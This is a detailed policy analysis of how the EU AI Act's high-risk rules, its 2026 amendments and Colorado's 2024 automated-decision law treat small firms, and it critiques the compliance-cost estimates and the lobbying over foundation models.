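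In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average €170,000 system, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, pointed out that the Commission had left some costs out of its assessment, and that the Center had missed the difference between this assessment and the CEPS study. One omission was the quality management system, which Commission staff said would be "misleading" to include, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*. Much of the gap between the few thousand euros officials could quote and the few hundred thousand critics could quote came from this one disputed item.

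### Later estimates

In 2022 the consultancy Intellera modelled an AI provider with 150 staff and €23.2 million in revenue. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, in *The AI Act*, calculated its costs in four ways:

| Method | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the 2021 cost per system to all revenue | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
| Apply it to research and development spending only | €610,947 | 2.7% |
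| Add up software fees, 4% of R&D and certification | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with free help from EU-funded digital hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The highest estimate is 17 times the lowest for the same imaginary firm. The €4 million estimate is hard to take seriously because it treats all sales as the cost of building a new high-risk system. Pellegrino and colleagues preferred the third method, but it counts €71,400 a year as a software subscription, when in the 2021 study that sum was an employee's salary and an audit fee. It also leaves out the initial set-up. In *The AI Act*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance promoted the paper to its members with the warning that high compliance costs could cripple small firms, although Pellegrino and colleagues' preferred estimate was 1.3% of revenue.

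Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards*, a study from the German AI Association. The organisations included Mistral, which develops AI models, and the defence company Helsing. The study reported significant yearly costs and a need for at least 12 months to implement technical standards, when the timetable left about six. Interviews can pick up costs that a table of minutes misses, but these companies were describing rules they had not yet had to follow. Helsing is also an odd guide to the Act's costs, as the Act doesn't apply to purely military systems. Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing, and Ebel works there too.

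### The old numbers in 2026

In March 2026, while EU legislators were negotiating changes to the Act, Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for a delay and lighter treatment of industrial products. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year.

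A footnote traces the €320,000 to the 2021 study, but €319,000 is that study's highest figure for a firm of that size, and Bonefeld-Dahl uses it as the low end of a new range. The €319,000 already includes the first year's upkeep, which Bonefeld-Dahl adds again. It also applies to a firm with no quality management system, while the article is about manufacturers of machines and medical devices, which it says already follow the world's strictest rules for their sectors.

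The footnote for the €600,000 figure cites the German study and lists €300,000 in annual operational costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. At least one of these is a yearly cost, not an initial one. The certification and personnel costs also add up to about the same amount as the operational costs, so the total may count the same money twice.

The article repeats the 40% of profits and the 20% fall in investment without giving a source for either. The €31 billion appears only in the headline. The text gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, which over five years would be about half the headline figure.

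Sources other than lobby groups also repeated the figures. DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, described the 17% as a share of total AI investment costs. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, an article for IT auditors, did the same, arrived at €11.9 billion for 2025, and then said that high-risk systems would cost extra, although the 17% applied only to high-risk systems. In December 2025, dotmagazine (2025) still gave the range of €193,000 to €330,000 and called such sums "existential threats". The appliedAI researchers quoted €216,000 to €319,000 as the total cost of complying with the Act, though that range excludes the €29,277 for the technical requirements. This error makes the law look cheaper, but most of the others made it look more expensive.

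### What a small provider and a small deployer can expect to pay

No one has published measured costs of complying with the high-risk rules, which can't be measured in full until the rules apply. The available evidence is indirect. Bonefeld-Dahl describes an unnamed manufacturer that developed a camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night, then abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. That is a real cost if the account is accurate, but it is one case from an interested party. The appliedAI researchers found no difference in private funding between high-risk start-ups and others, which might mean that investors expect modest costs or that they haven't thought about them yet.

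Experience with the GDPR suggests that measuring the AI Act's costs to small firms will not settle the debate over them quickly. Renda and colleagues collected surveys of the GDPR's costs. In one, 51% of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000. In another, from the privacy software company DataGrail, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000.

The 2021 formula needs at least one correction for the 12-person provider of hiring software. Renda and colleagues assumed that an outside body would audit every provider. The Act as adopted lets providers assess themselves for most uses on its high-risk list, including recruitment and credit scoring. Without auditors' fees, the formula gives about €132,000 to €188,000 in the first year. Adding the €29,277 for the technical requirements brings the total to between €160,000 and €217,000 in the first year and around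 €90,000 in each later year. A firm with €2 million in revenue would pay 8% to 11% of it in the first year and 4% to 5% in each later year.

Those percentages are large enough to matter, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. More than two thirds of the yearly cost is the salary of a full-time compliance employee, and a company of 12 might manage with someone working one day a week. A firm that already documents and tests its product would also pay less, and a second product would cost much less than the first because the firm would already have its quality management system. Costs could also be higher than estimated. Most experts at the 2021 workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and doubling that rate would double the salary. Renda and colleagues also left out lawyers and consultants, whom small firms are more likely to need, and did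 not put a price on delays in reaching the market.

A small deployer can expect much lower costs. The Commission's 2021 memorandum estimated that staff time for overseeing a high-risk system would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year, and Renda and colleagues estimated a similar €7,764 for human oversight. A company that uses such a system to hire three people a year would presumably spend less, and a hairdresser with a booking chatbot should pay close to nothing.

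Deployers may also pay through higher prices. If the hiring software company passed on its whole €90,000 a year to four customers, each would pay €22,500 more a year. With 400 customers, each would pay €225 more.

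## What did small firms get in the 2024 AI Act?

EU lawmakers heard the burden argument throughout the three years they spent on the Act. They responded with a simpler documentation form, cheaper outside assessments, lower maximum fines and public advice for small firms, but no general size exemption from the high-risk requirements. A 12-person firm that sells hiring software has to meet the same high-risk requirements as Microsoft would for the same product. Both must manage the product's risks, check their training data, keep logs, let a person oversee the system and test its accuracy.

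The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, agreed on their position in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the law was published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, as the European Sources Online timeline shows.

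### Why there is no size exemption

The European Commission responded to worries about cost mainly by limiting mandatory requirements to high-risk systems. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum*, it considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems. Under the option it chose, a company that makes a booking chatbot avoids the high-risk requirements whether it has five employees or 50,000. To offset "possible disadvantages for SMEs", the Commission added regulatory sandboxes and told assessment bodies to consider SMEs' interests when setting fees.

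Few small firms had taken part in the public consultation on these plans. Of the 1,215 contributions, 222 came from individual companies, and about 92 of those companies (41.5%) were SMEs.

The high-risk rules follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's older safety law for goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The recitals of the near-final text, reproduced in the law firm Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), describe the Act in those terms. Under this framework, a manufacturer checks its product against a list of requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking, which lets it sell the product anywhere in the EU. The duties depend on the product and what it is for, so a workshop with four employees that makes wooden toys has to meet the same safety requirements as Lego, and the CE marking means the same thing to a parent buying from either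 company.

A size exemption would have fit this system badly. Some high-risk AI is built into products that older safety laws already cover, so a small manufacturer would have had to prove that its medical device was safe but not the AI that controls it. The exemption would also have been very wide, since large companies make up less than 0.2% of EU firms. Their share of companies selling high-risk AI is surely higher. A hiring tool from a firm with 12 staff and 400 customers could also easily rank more job applicants than one a bank builds for itself.

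These are reasons to keep the requirements for everyone, but they leave open how much paperwork a small firm should have to produce to show that it meets them.

The governments' negotiating text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), went further, with two exemptions based on firm size. It freed microenterprises from the duty to run a quality management system and all SMEs from the planned duties on general-purpose AI. Neither exemption applied to firms with partner or linked companies, presumably to stop a large group from moving its AI business into a tiny subsidiary. Neither survived the negotiations with Parliament.

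### The four provisions

#### Technical documentation

Article 11 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives SMEs a simpler way to complete the technical file that providers of high-risk systems must write. The file describes how the system works, what data went into it and how the provider tested it. SMEs may supply this information on a form that the Commission has to design, and outside assessors must accept the form. Governments had asked for lighter documentation for SMEs in 2022.

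An SME that wants the simplified route has to use the Commission's form, which covers the same subjects as the full file, so the duty is scaled down. The value of the simplified route depends almost entirely on how good the form is.

#### Support and lower fees

Article 62 requires member states to offer SMEs training, a channel for questions and priority places in regulatory sandboxes. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 62* shows that priority goes to SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU, though other small firms may still apply. Article 62 also reduces fees for outside assessments in line with a firm's size and market.

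The fee reduction helps only firms that pay for an outside assessment. A small maker of medical devices may benefit, but the hiring-software firm gets nothing from it because it can assess itself.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, count the sandboxes and SME support among the Act's benefits, along with legal certainty and customers' trust. They argue partly by analogy with aviation and medicines, where strict safety rules accompanied growing public confidence. The analogy has some merit, but airlines and drug companies are mostly large, so it is weak evidence that a firm of 12 people will gain more than it loses.

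#### Quality management

The quality management system is the most expensive item in the 2021 cost estimates, and the one the institutions disagreed on most clearly. The Commission's proposal required providers to set up a system proportionate to their size. The governments wanted to exempt microenterprises. Parliament kept the duty for everyone. Its amendments retained the reference to size but added that providers must in any event respect the "degree of rigour" needed to comply (European Parliament, 2024).

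The final Act keeps Parliament's wording in Article 17 and a reduced version of the governments' exemption in Article 63. Article 63 allows microenterprises without partner or linked companies to meet certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified manner. The Commission must write guidelines on which elements qualify, and the simplification may not lower the level of protection.

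In 2024, a firm with 12 employees and €2 million in revenue was too big for the AI Act's relief on its costliest duty, but it would have qualified with nine employees. The Act gave most SMEs a simpler form for the technical file, but for the costliest duty it gave them only a general instruction to be proportionate.

#### Fines

The Act sets two limits on the fine for each kind of breach, an amount in euros and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher limit applies to large firms, but under Article 99 the lower one applies to SMEs.

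| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Large firm with €2 billion turnover | SME with €2 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €140,000 |
| Breaking high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €60,000 |
| Giving authorities false information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €20,000 |

The two firms in the table face the same maximum fine as a share of turnover. Without the SME rule, the smaller one could have been fined €15 million, or seven and a half years' revenue, for breaking a high-risk duty. The rule is probably the most valuable of the four provisions to a small firm that worries about being ruined by a mistake, although it saves nothing for a firm that complies.

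The rule has two odd effects. When a firm with €50 million in turnover grows out of the SME category, its maximum fine for a high-risk breach rises from €1.5 million to €15 million, with no change in its product. And on a literal reading, a start-up that had no sales in the previous year would face a maximum fine of zero, though authorities could still order it to take the product off the market.

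### Relief that does not mention size

The biggest concession to small deployers in the negotiations concerned fundamental rights assessments and did not depend on headcount. Parliament wanted nearly every organisation that uses a system on the high-risk list to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. This would have included a builder with 15 employees who buys software to rank job applicants. The governments had proposed no such duty.

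In July 2023 the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs the governments' meetings, suggested a compromise in a briefing note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). It asked governments whether they could accept the assessment if only public-sector users had to carry it out. The final duty is slightly wider, covering public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It exempts both the builder and a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees that uses the same hiring software.

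### What small firms lost

Parliament had also proposed a rule that would have helped small firms at the expense of large ones. Small providers often build their products on a much bigger supplier's model or tool and have to accept that supplier's standard contract. Article 28a of Parliament's text would have made unfair terms in such contracts non-binding if the supplier had imposed them on an SME or start-up.

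Under the article, a term was unfair if it excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence, passed the supplier's fines under the Act on to the customer, or gave the supplier the sole right to decide whether its documentation matched the contract. If the two sides disagreed over whether the SME had been able to influence a term, the supplier had to prove that the SME had.

A ban on unfair contract terms would have mattered to a small hiring-software firm because it can't write a complete technical file on its own. It needs to know how the underlying model was tested, and if the supplier won't tell it, the small firm is still the one that breaks the high-risk rules. The final Act doesn't ban unfair terms. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information and help it will give, and the EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms. A small firm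 can therefore demand an agreement, but it has little power over what the agreement contains.

Parliament also lost part of what it wanted on sandboxes. Under its text, a system that had successfully left a sandbox would have been presumed to meet the requirements tested there. The governments' 2022 position had no such presumption. In 2023 the presidency was prepared to discuss this presumption if providers included the sandbox results in their declaration of conformity, but the final Act only requires authorities to take those results positively into account. Parliament did succeed in making sandboxes mandatory. The 2024 Act required every member state to set one up, alone or jointly with others, while the governments had wanted this to be optional.

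### The dispute over foundation models

Small firms had conflicting interests in the last big argument over the Act, which was about foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT (the Act calls them general-purpose AI models). Firms that build on these models benefit if the developers have to document and test them, but some small firms are developers and would have to do that work.

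The governments' 2022 text would have left most of the details of these duties to later legislation and exempted SMEs from them. Even a laboratory with 200 staff and €1 billion in the bank could have qualified for the exemption. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributed the delay to pressure from American technology companies. Parliament had also postponed the question at that stage.

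Parliament then changed course with its June 2023 text, which placed duties on every developer of a foundation model, regardless of size, even if the developer gave the model away under an open licence. Developers had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their data for bias, run a quality management system, register the model and keep its documentation for ten years.

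#### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

*Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, by Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, is an opponent's account of the lobbying. It reports that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft sent their chief executives to meet European leaders. It also reports that in 2023, 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials were with industry. These figures measure access, but they combine all companies, so they can't show whether Google or a start-up had more influence.

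Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied their own governments against the foundation-model rules. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. Together with a venture capital investor and the chair of Airbus, a large company, O also started an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. By then the argument was as much about competition between European and American firms as about competition between small and large ones.

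In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. They also opposed rules that would initially bind only the largest developers, most of them American. They feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if those developers were under fewer rules.

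It is unusual for a paper on the side of start-ups to accept that a rule can help a small firm sell its product and to reject relief based on size. But under the paper's plan, Google and OpenAI would have escaped binding rules along with Mistral.

#### What each side conceded

The December 2023 deal split foundation models into two groups. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and it gives the developer extra duties. Officials at the time expected this threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini.

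| Duty | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | all models | all models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Publish a summary of training material | generative models, for copyrighted data | all models |
| Assess and reduce risks | all models | systemic-risk models only |
| Meet cybersecurity standards | all models | systemic-risk models only |
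| Run a quality management system | all models | none |

France, Germany and Italy had to accept binding duties, backed by fines, for every developer. Parliament conceded that the most expensive duties would apply only to the largest models. Mistral, which had released models openly, also gained from the open-source exception.

The lower cap on fines for SMEs in Article 99 does not extend to the separate fines for general-purpose models. Developers of these models, including SMEs, face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with €10 million in sales, the maximum is one and a half times its annual revenue.

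#### A start-up's interest or cover for larger firms?

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had good reasons of their own to oppose Parliament's text. Testing a model with independent experts is mostly a fixed cost, so it would have been a heavier burden on a new developer than on OpenAI. A company that gives its model away also can't recover that cost by charging for the model. It is reasonable to object that compliance costs little compared with training, but that objection is weaker for a developer that trains modest models cheaply.

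Vranken saw the start-ups' campaign as unexpected support for Big Tech, which was lobbying against the same rules. The start-ups could have helped Big Tech without coordinating with it. The joint paper's proposals would also have freed the developers with the most users and the most capable models from binding duties, and small firms building on those models would have had no legal right to documentation.

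Microsoft's later investment in Mistral made the second interpretation more popular, but it is poor evidence that Mistral was speaking for Microsoft during the negotiations, because it came after them. The investment does show that the start-ups and the giants were less separate than the slogans about European sovereignty suggested. The EU's ownership rules also let a giant hold just under 25% of a company without affecting its status as an SME.

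The contents of the two proposals are better evidence than their backers' motives. The joint paper would have reduced the duties on all developers, and the largest had the most to gain because Parliament's rules would have applied to their most widely used products. The compute threshold relieved Mistral and Aleph Alpha of most of the same duties but kept them for GPT-4. If the aim was to protect European start-ups, the threshold largely achieved that without the wider exemption their governments had requested.

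## Who gained from the EU's 2026 amendments?

Small firms gained from the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, but mostly from changes that also benefited the largest firms. The Commission estimated companies' savings from four of the changes, and the only one restricted to companies below a certain size accounts for less than 1% of the total. Another change with a size restriction, which the Commission did not estimate, may be worth much more.

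### From the Draghi report to the new regulation

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report for the European Commission on Europe's competitiveness. One of his complaints was that accumulated EU rules held companies back. The Commission set out to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for SMEs, before the end of 2029, according to its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). Officials used the same reasoning in the *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) to extend SME relief to somewhat larger firms.

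The Commission proposed amending the AI Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital laws. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing in the proposal's memorandum that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. Its staff published cost estimates instead.

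Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. It differs from the proposal in several ways that affect the cost estimates.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Regulation, July 2026 |
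|---|---|---|
| High-risk deadlines | when standards are ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's AI literacy | companies have no general duty | companies must take measures to support it |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | no longer necessary | still necessary, with less information |
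| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | by February 2027 | by 2 December 2026 |
| Machinery | guidelines on how the AI Act fits with machinery law | machinery leaves the directly applicable high-risk rules |

Legislators gave companies less relief than the Commission had proposed on literacy, registration and content marking, but more on machinery. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies had advised against dropping the literacy and registration duties. Legislators also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which applies to firms of every size.

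### Changes with a size limit

| Change | Who gains | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | small mid-caps (SMEs already had it) | €2.5 million a year |
| Simpler version of some parts of the quality management system | SMEs with 10 or more staff (microenterprises already had it) | none |
| Quality management in proportion to size | SMEs and small mid-caps, by name | none |
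| Lower maximum fines | small mid-caps (SMEs already had them) | none |
| Priority in a planned EU-level sandbox | SMEs and small mid-caps | none |

The proportionality rule changes little, because the 2024 Act already required every provider to fit its quality management system to its size. The sandbox priority is also limited. Legislators left Article 62 unchanged, so the Act still reserves priority in national sandboxes and reduced assessment fees for SMEs.

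The change to fines is worth more. For a small mid-cap with €150 million in turnover, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules has fallen from €15 million to €4.5 million. The new limit does not cover banned practices, for which the same firm can still be fined up to €35 million. SMEs get the lower limit for banned practices too.

The €2.5 million saving on documentation comes from a calculation in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Staff assumed that the simplified form would save 1,250 small mid-caps a quarter of an €8,000 cost, or €2,000 each. To estimate the number of firms, they started with 38,000 small mid-caps, noted that 41% of large companies use AI, and assumed that a third of those also develop it and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. Those steps give about 520 firms, which would save about €1 million a year in total.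 Leaving out the 41% gives roughly the published 1,250.

Staff estimated that 7,000 more SMEs would qualify for the simpler quality management system but did not estimate their savings, which depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write. By the 2021 formula, a 12-person provider of hiring software would pay between €45,000 and €90,000 to set up the system. If the guidelines cut that by a quarter, the share that staff assumed for documentation, the firm would save between €11,000 and €22,000. If all 7,000 firms saved that much, the one-time total would be between €80 million and €160 million. This is a guess, but it suggests that the Commission's table leaves out the most valuable of the size-limited changes.

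As in the 2024 Act, a firm with a partner or linked company does not qualify for the simpler system. A start-up with nine employees and a 30% corporate shareholder therefore has to set up the full system, while an independent company with 200 employees can use the simpler one.

### Changes for firms of any size

| Change | Commission's estimate for companies |
|---|---|
| High-risk deadlines 12 or 16 months later | €68 million to €204 million a year |
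| Softer AI-literacy duty | €222.75 million a year, for removing the duty |
| Shorter registration of exempt systems | €148,500 a year, for removing the duty |
| Wider use of sensitive data to detect bias | none |
| Machinery outside the directly applicable rules | none |
| Narrower definition of a safety component | none |
| One EU supervisor for some systems | none |

The amendments delayed the rules for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, by 16 months, and for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12. Staff reasoned that complying before the standards existed would cost companies more, and estimated how much more from a survey of companies that had volunteered to prepare for the Act early.

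That survey had 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. On this question, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% by between 50% and 80%, and 27% by between 20% and 50%. The rest gave no figure, and the Commission's average increase of 34% is correct only if they all expected no increase. Excluding them, the average is about 57% and the saving is between €113 million and €340 million. The saving also depends on the standards arriving before December 2027, because the final text has fixed dates.

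The literacy estimate is based on 222,750 companies each saving €1,000 a year. Legislators softened the duty but kept it, so companies will save less than that. Legislators also kept the register, which eliminated most of the registration saving. Providers now omit their summary of why a system is exempt and the list of countries where they sell it. The summary was probably the most useful entry for the public.

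The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when they needed it to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Businesses had asked for the test to be loosened from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but it was not. One condition bars anyone outside the company from accessing the data, which may be a problem for small firms. On a literal reading, a firm with no statistician can't send the data to an outside one.

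Machinery makers of all sizes gain from a change that the Commission had not proposed. The high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The regulation calls for a consistent level of protection, so manufacturers should have less duplicate paperwork but still have to make their products safe. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which helps more companies than the machinery change does. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

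Large companies are the most obvious winners from the change in supervision. The Commission's AI Office becomes the only supervisor of most systems based on their provider's own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Commission staff expected this to cover at least 230 systems and up to 100 on platforms. Google would deal with one authority instead of the 27 it might have faced, but the AI Office can inspect its premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

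Small providers gained some leverage over the larger companies whose models they build on, for example when a supplier won't explain how it tested its model. Article 25 already required a written agreement between the two sides. The amended version names AI models, and breaking the article can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The article is still weaker than the ban on unfair contract terms that Parliament failed to secure in 2023. It also binds both sides, so a small provider without an agreement risks a fine too.

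### Who gets the savings?

The Commission's estimated savings for companies add up to between €293 million and €429 million a year, of which €2.5 million comes from a change limited to companies below a certain size. But in its press release, *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (copy hosted by CDE Almería), the Commission attributed savings of "at least €225 million per year" to simplifications for SMEs and small mid-caps. The €2.5 million and the €222.75 million saving from the literacy change add up to €225.25 million, so the Commission seems to have counted the literacy saving as relief for smaller firms, although large companies such as Microsoft benefit from it too.

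Most companies that use AI are small, so the press release could still be roughly right about who gets the savings. About 43,000 EU firms are too big to be SMEs. If 41% of them use AI, they make up some 17,800 of the 222,750 companies in the literacy estimate, and at €1,000 per company, SMEs would get 92% of the saving. But Commission staff noted that training costs rise with the number of employees. If the €1,000 average is right but each large firm would have spent €10,000, large firms would get €178 million, or 80% of the saving. The Commission's figures are not enough to tell which split is closer to the truth.

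Under the earlier estimates, the hiring-software firm with €2 million in revenue would pay around €90,000 a year to keep complying after the first year. The 16-month delay therefore saves it about €120,000, or 6% of a year's revenue. If a company with €2 billion in revenue sold 20 high-risk systems and paid the 2021 study's yearly cost of €29,277 for each, plus the cost of one compliance employee, the delay would save it about €860,000, or 0.04% of a year's revenue.

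The large company saves seven times as much money, but the small one saves far more relative to its size. The delay therefore provides the kind of relief that people who make the burden argument want. It also leaves the large company's 20 products outside the high-risk rules for another 16 months, and those products probably affect many more people than the small company's one product.

Legislators could have delayed the rules only for SMEs and small mid-caps. The hiring-software firm would have saved just as much, and the larger company would have had to comply in August 2026. Large companies would then have had to guess what the authorities wanted, because the standards were missing for everyone. That is a reasonable argument for a general delay, but it has nothing to do with firm size.

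The Commission estimated the savings from the amendments but not what other people would lose. Its staff acknowledged that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, including workers' rights, but judged this proportionate. Trade unions have reason to disagree, since the high-risk list includes software that selects, evaluates and monitors employees. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the estimates for the wider package too simple and one-sided, and warns that looser rules may entrench large foreign technology companies. The criticism of the estimates also holds for the AI estimates, but the warning is harder to apply to the delay, which narrows the gap in compliance costs between small and large providers.

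The estimates also don't show how much the amendments contribute to the 35% target for SMEs. When asked on the SME assessment form which savings counted towards the target, Commission staff replied that all of them applied to SMEs and larger companies "without discrimination".

### What small and large firms asked for

Technology firms of different sizes wanted many of the same things. The European AI Forum (EAIF), an umbrella group for national associations including the German AI Association, called for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025). It argued that companies need at least a year to put the standards into practice, and that start-ups and SMEs could not do so in the time left. The German association had reported the same need for 12 months after interviewing AI companies. EAIF also objected that firms in sectors such as machinery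 and medicine would have to document the same things twice. The amendments gave EAIF a delay at the lower end of its range and gave machinery makers a separate route.

ACT, the app developers' trade association, had pressed for the extension to small mid-caps because it expects many of its members to outgrow the SME limits. ACT (2026) welcomed that change, along with the extra room for testing and the softer literacy duty. It was disappointed that developers of general-purpose models got no similar delay and that the package contained more legal changes than templates and practical guidance.

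That disappointment matches what small firms told the Commission. In a survey of SMEs with 106 responses, the most common difficulty with the AI Act was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied (30%), followed by access to standards and guidance (18%). Only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. Commission staff wrote that larger companies tended to focus on changing the law, while SMEs "heavily emphasised" support tools, subsidised assessments, guidelines and toolkits.

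Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for lobbying transparency, compared the Commission's package article by article with the requests of large technology firms. The comparison relies on documents that anyone can check, and it can show that a change served those firms' interests. It is much harder to show that their lobbying caused the change, because others may have made the same request. Readers can check whether others did so for the main changes in the Commission's record of its consultations.

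| Request | Who made it, according to Commission staff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later high-risk deadlines | businesses of all sizes, public authorities | yes |
| More supervision by the AI Office | businesses, many member states | yes, with exceptions |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | businesses | yes, with the strict test |
| Clearer or softer literacy duty | businesses, public authorities | partly |
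| Support tools and subsidised assessments | SMEs in particular | mostly guidance and a help desk |

For the first four requests, a match between a large firm's paper and the Commission's text is weak evidence of that firm's influence. A comparison also has to count the requests that failed, because any company that makes enough requests will look influential if only the matches are listed. Parliament and the Council later took back part of what the Commission had offered, so the proposal alone doesn't show what companies gained.

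The last row is better evidence that large firms had more influence, because the two groups' priorities differed there. Larger companies wanted legal amendments, and the Commission proposed a regulation full of them. The Commission could answer that guidance doesn't need legislation, and it did open an AI Act Service Desk and promise a long list of guidelines. But a hiring-software firm that wants to know whether its product is high-risk needs those guidelines more than it needs most of the new articles.

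### Did the delay only buy time?

ACT, which had wanted changes to the high-risk rules, pointed out that delaying a deadline does not reduce the cost of compliance. It put that cost at hundreds of thousands of euros for a single product, which is the disputed 2021 range again. Its point holds for any figure, though, because a firm that launches a new high-risk system in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements as before, with a simpler quality management system if it is an SME.

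A delay also hurts some firms. Consumer associations and some standards bodies told the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A small provider that hired a compliance employee in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 now competes for another 16 months with rivals that did not hire one.

However, the delay can also exempt more products from the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, those rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its provider later makes significant changes to the design. The 2024 Act already contained this exception, and the new dates give companies another 12 or 16 months to qualify for it. The 2026 regulation also makes clear that a company may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

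Suppose two start-ups sell nearly identical hiring tools, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. The second has to meet the high-risk requirements from its first sale. The first does not have to meet them until its tool's design changes significantly. That may happen soon if the company updates its software every few weeks, although firms will have a reason to call their updates minor. The exception favours firms already in the market, including small ones, over firms that have yet to enter it.

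## How did the argument change US state laws on automated decisions?

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state with a broad law on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law exempted many companies with fewer than 50 employees from its most expensive duties. Two years later, before the law had taken effect, legislators voted to drop those duties for companies of every size.

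### What the 2024 exemption covered

The law applied to "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and describe the systems on their websites.

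The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lifted the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement for any deployer that met all of these conditions for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees.
- It did not train the system on its own data.
- It used the system only for purposes that the developer had disclosed.
- The system's continued learning relied on data from other sources.
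- It gave consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied.

A garden centre with 15 employees that bought a tool to rank job applicants would have qualified for Colorado's exemption. If it had trained the tool on its own records of past hires, it would have lost the exemption, however small it was. This distinction is sensible because the developer can test a standard product once for all its customers, but nobody else has tested a version that the garden centre trained itself. The exemption therefore depended partly on how much risk a small firm added, which many versions of the burden argument leave out.

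The last condition was weaker because developers had to supply the information a deployer needed for an impact assessment, but not necessarily a finished assessment. On a literal reading, a small deployer that received no assessment had nothing to pass on and still qualified, so the tool might go unassessed.

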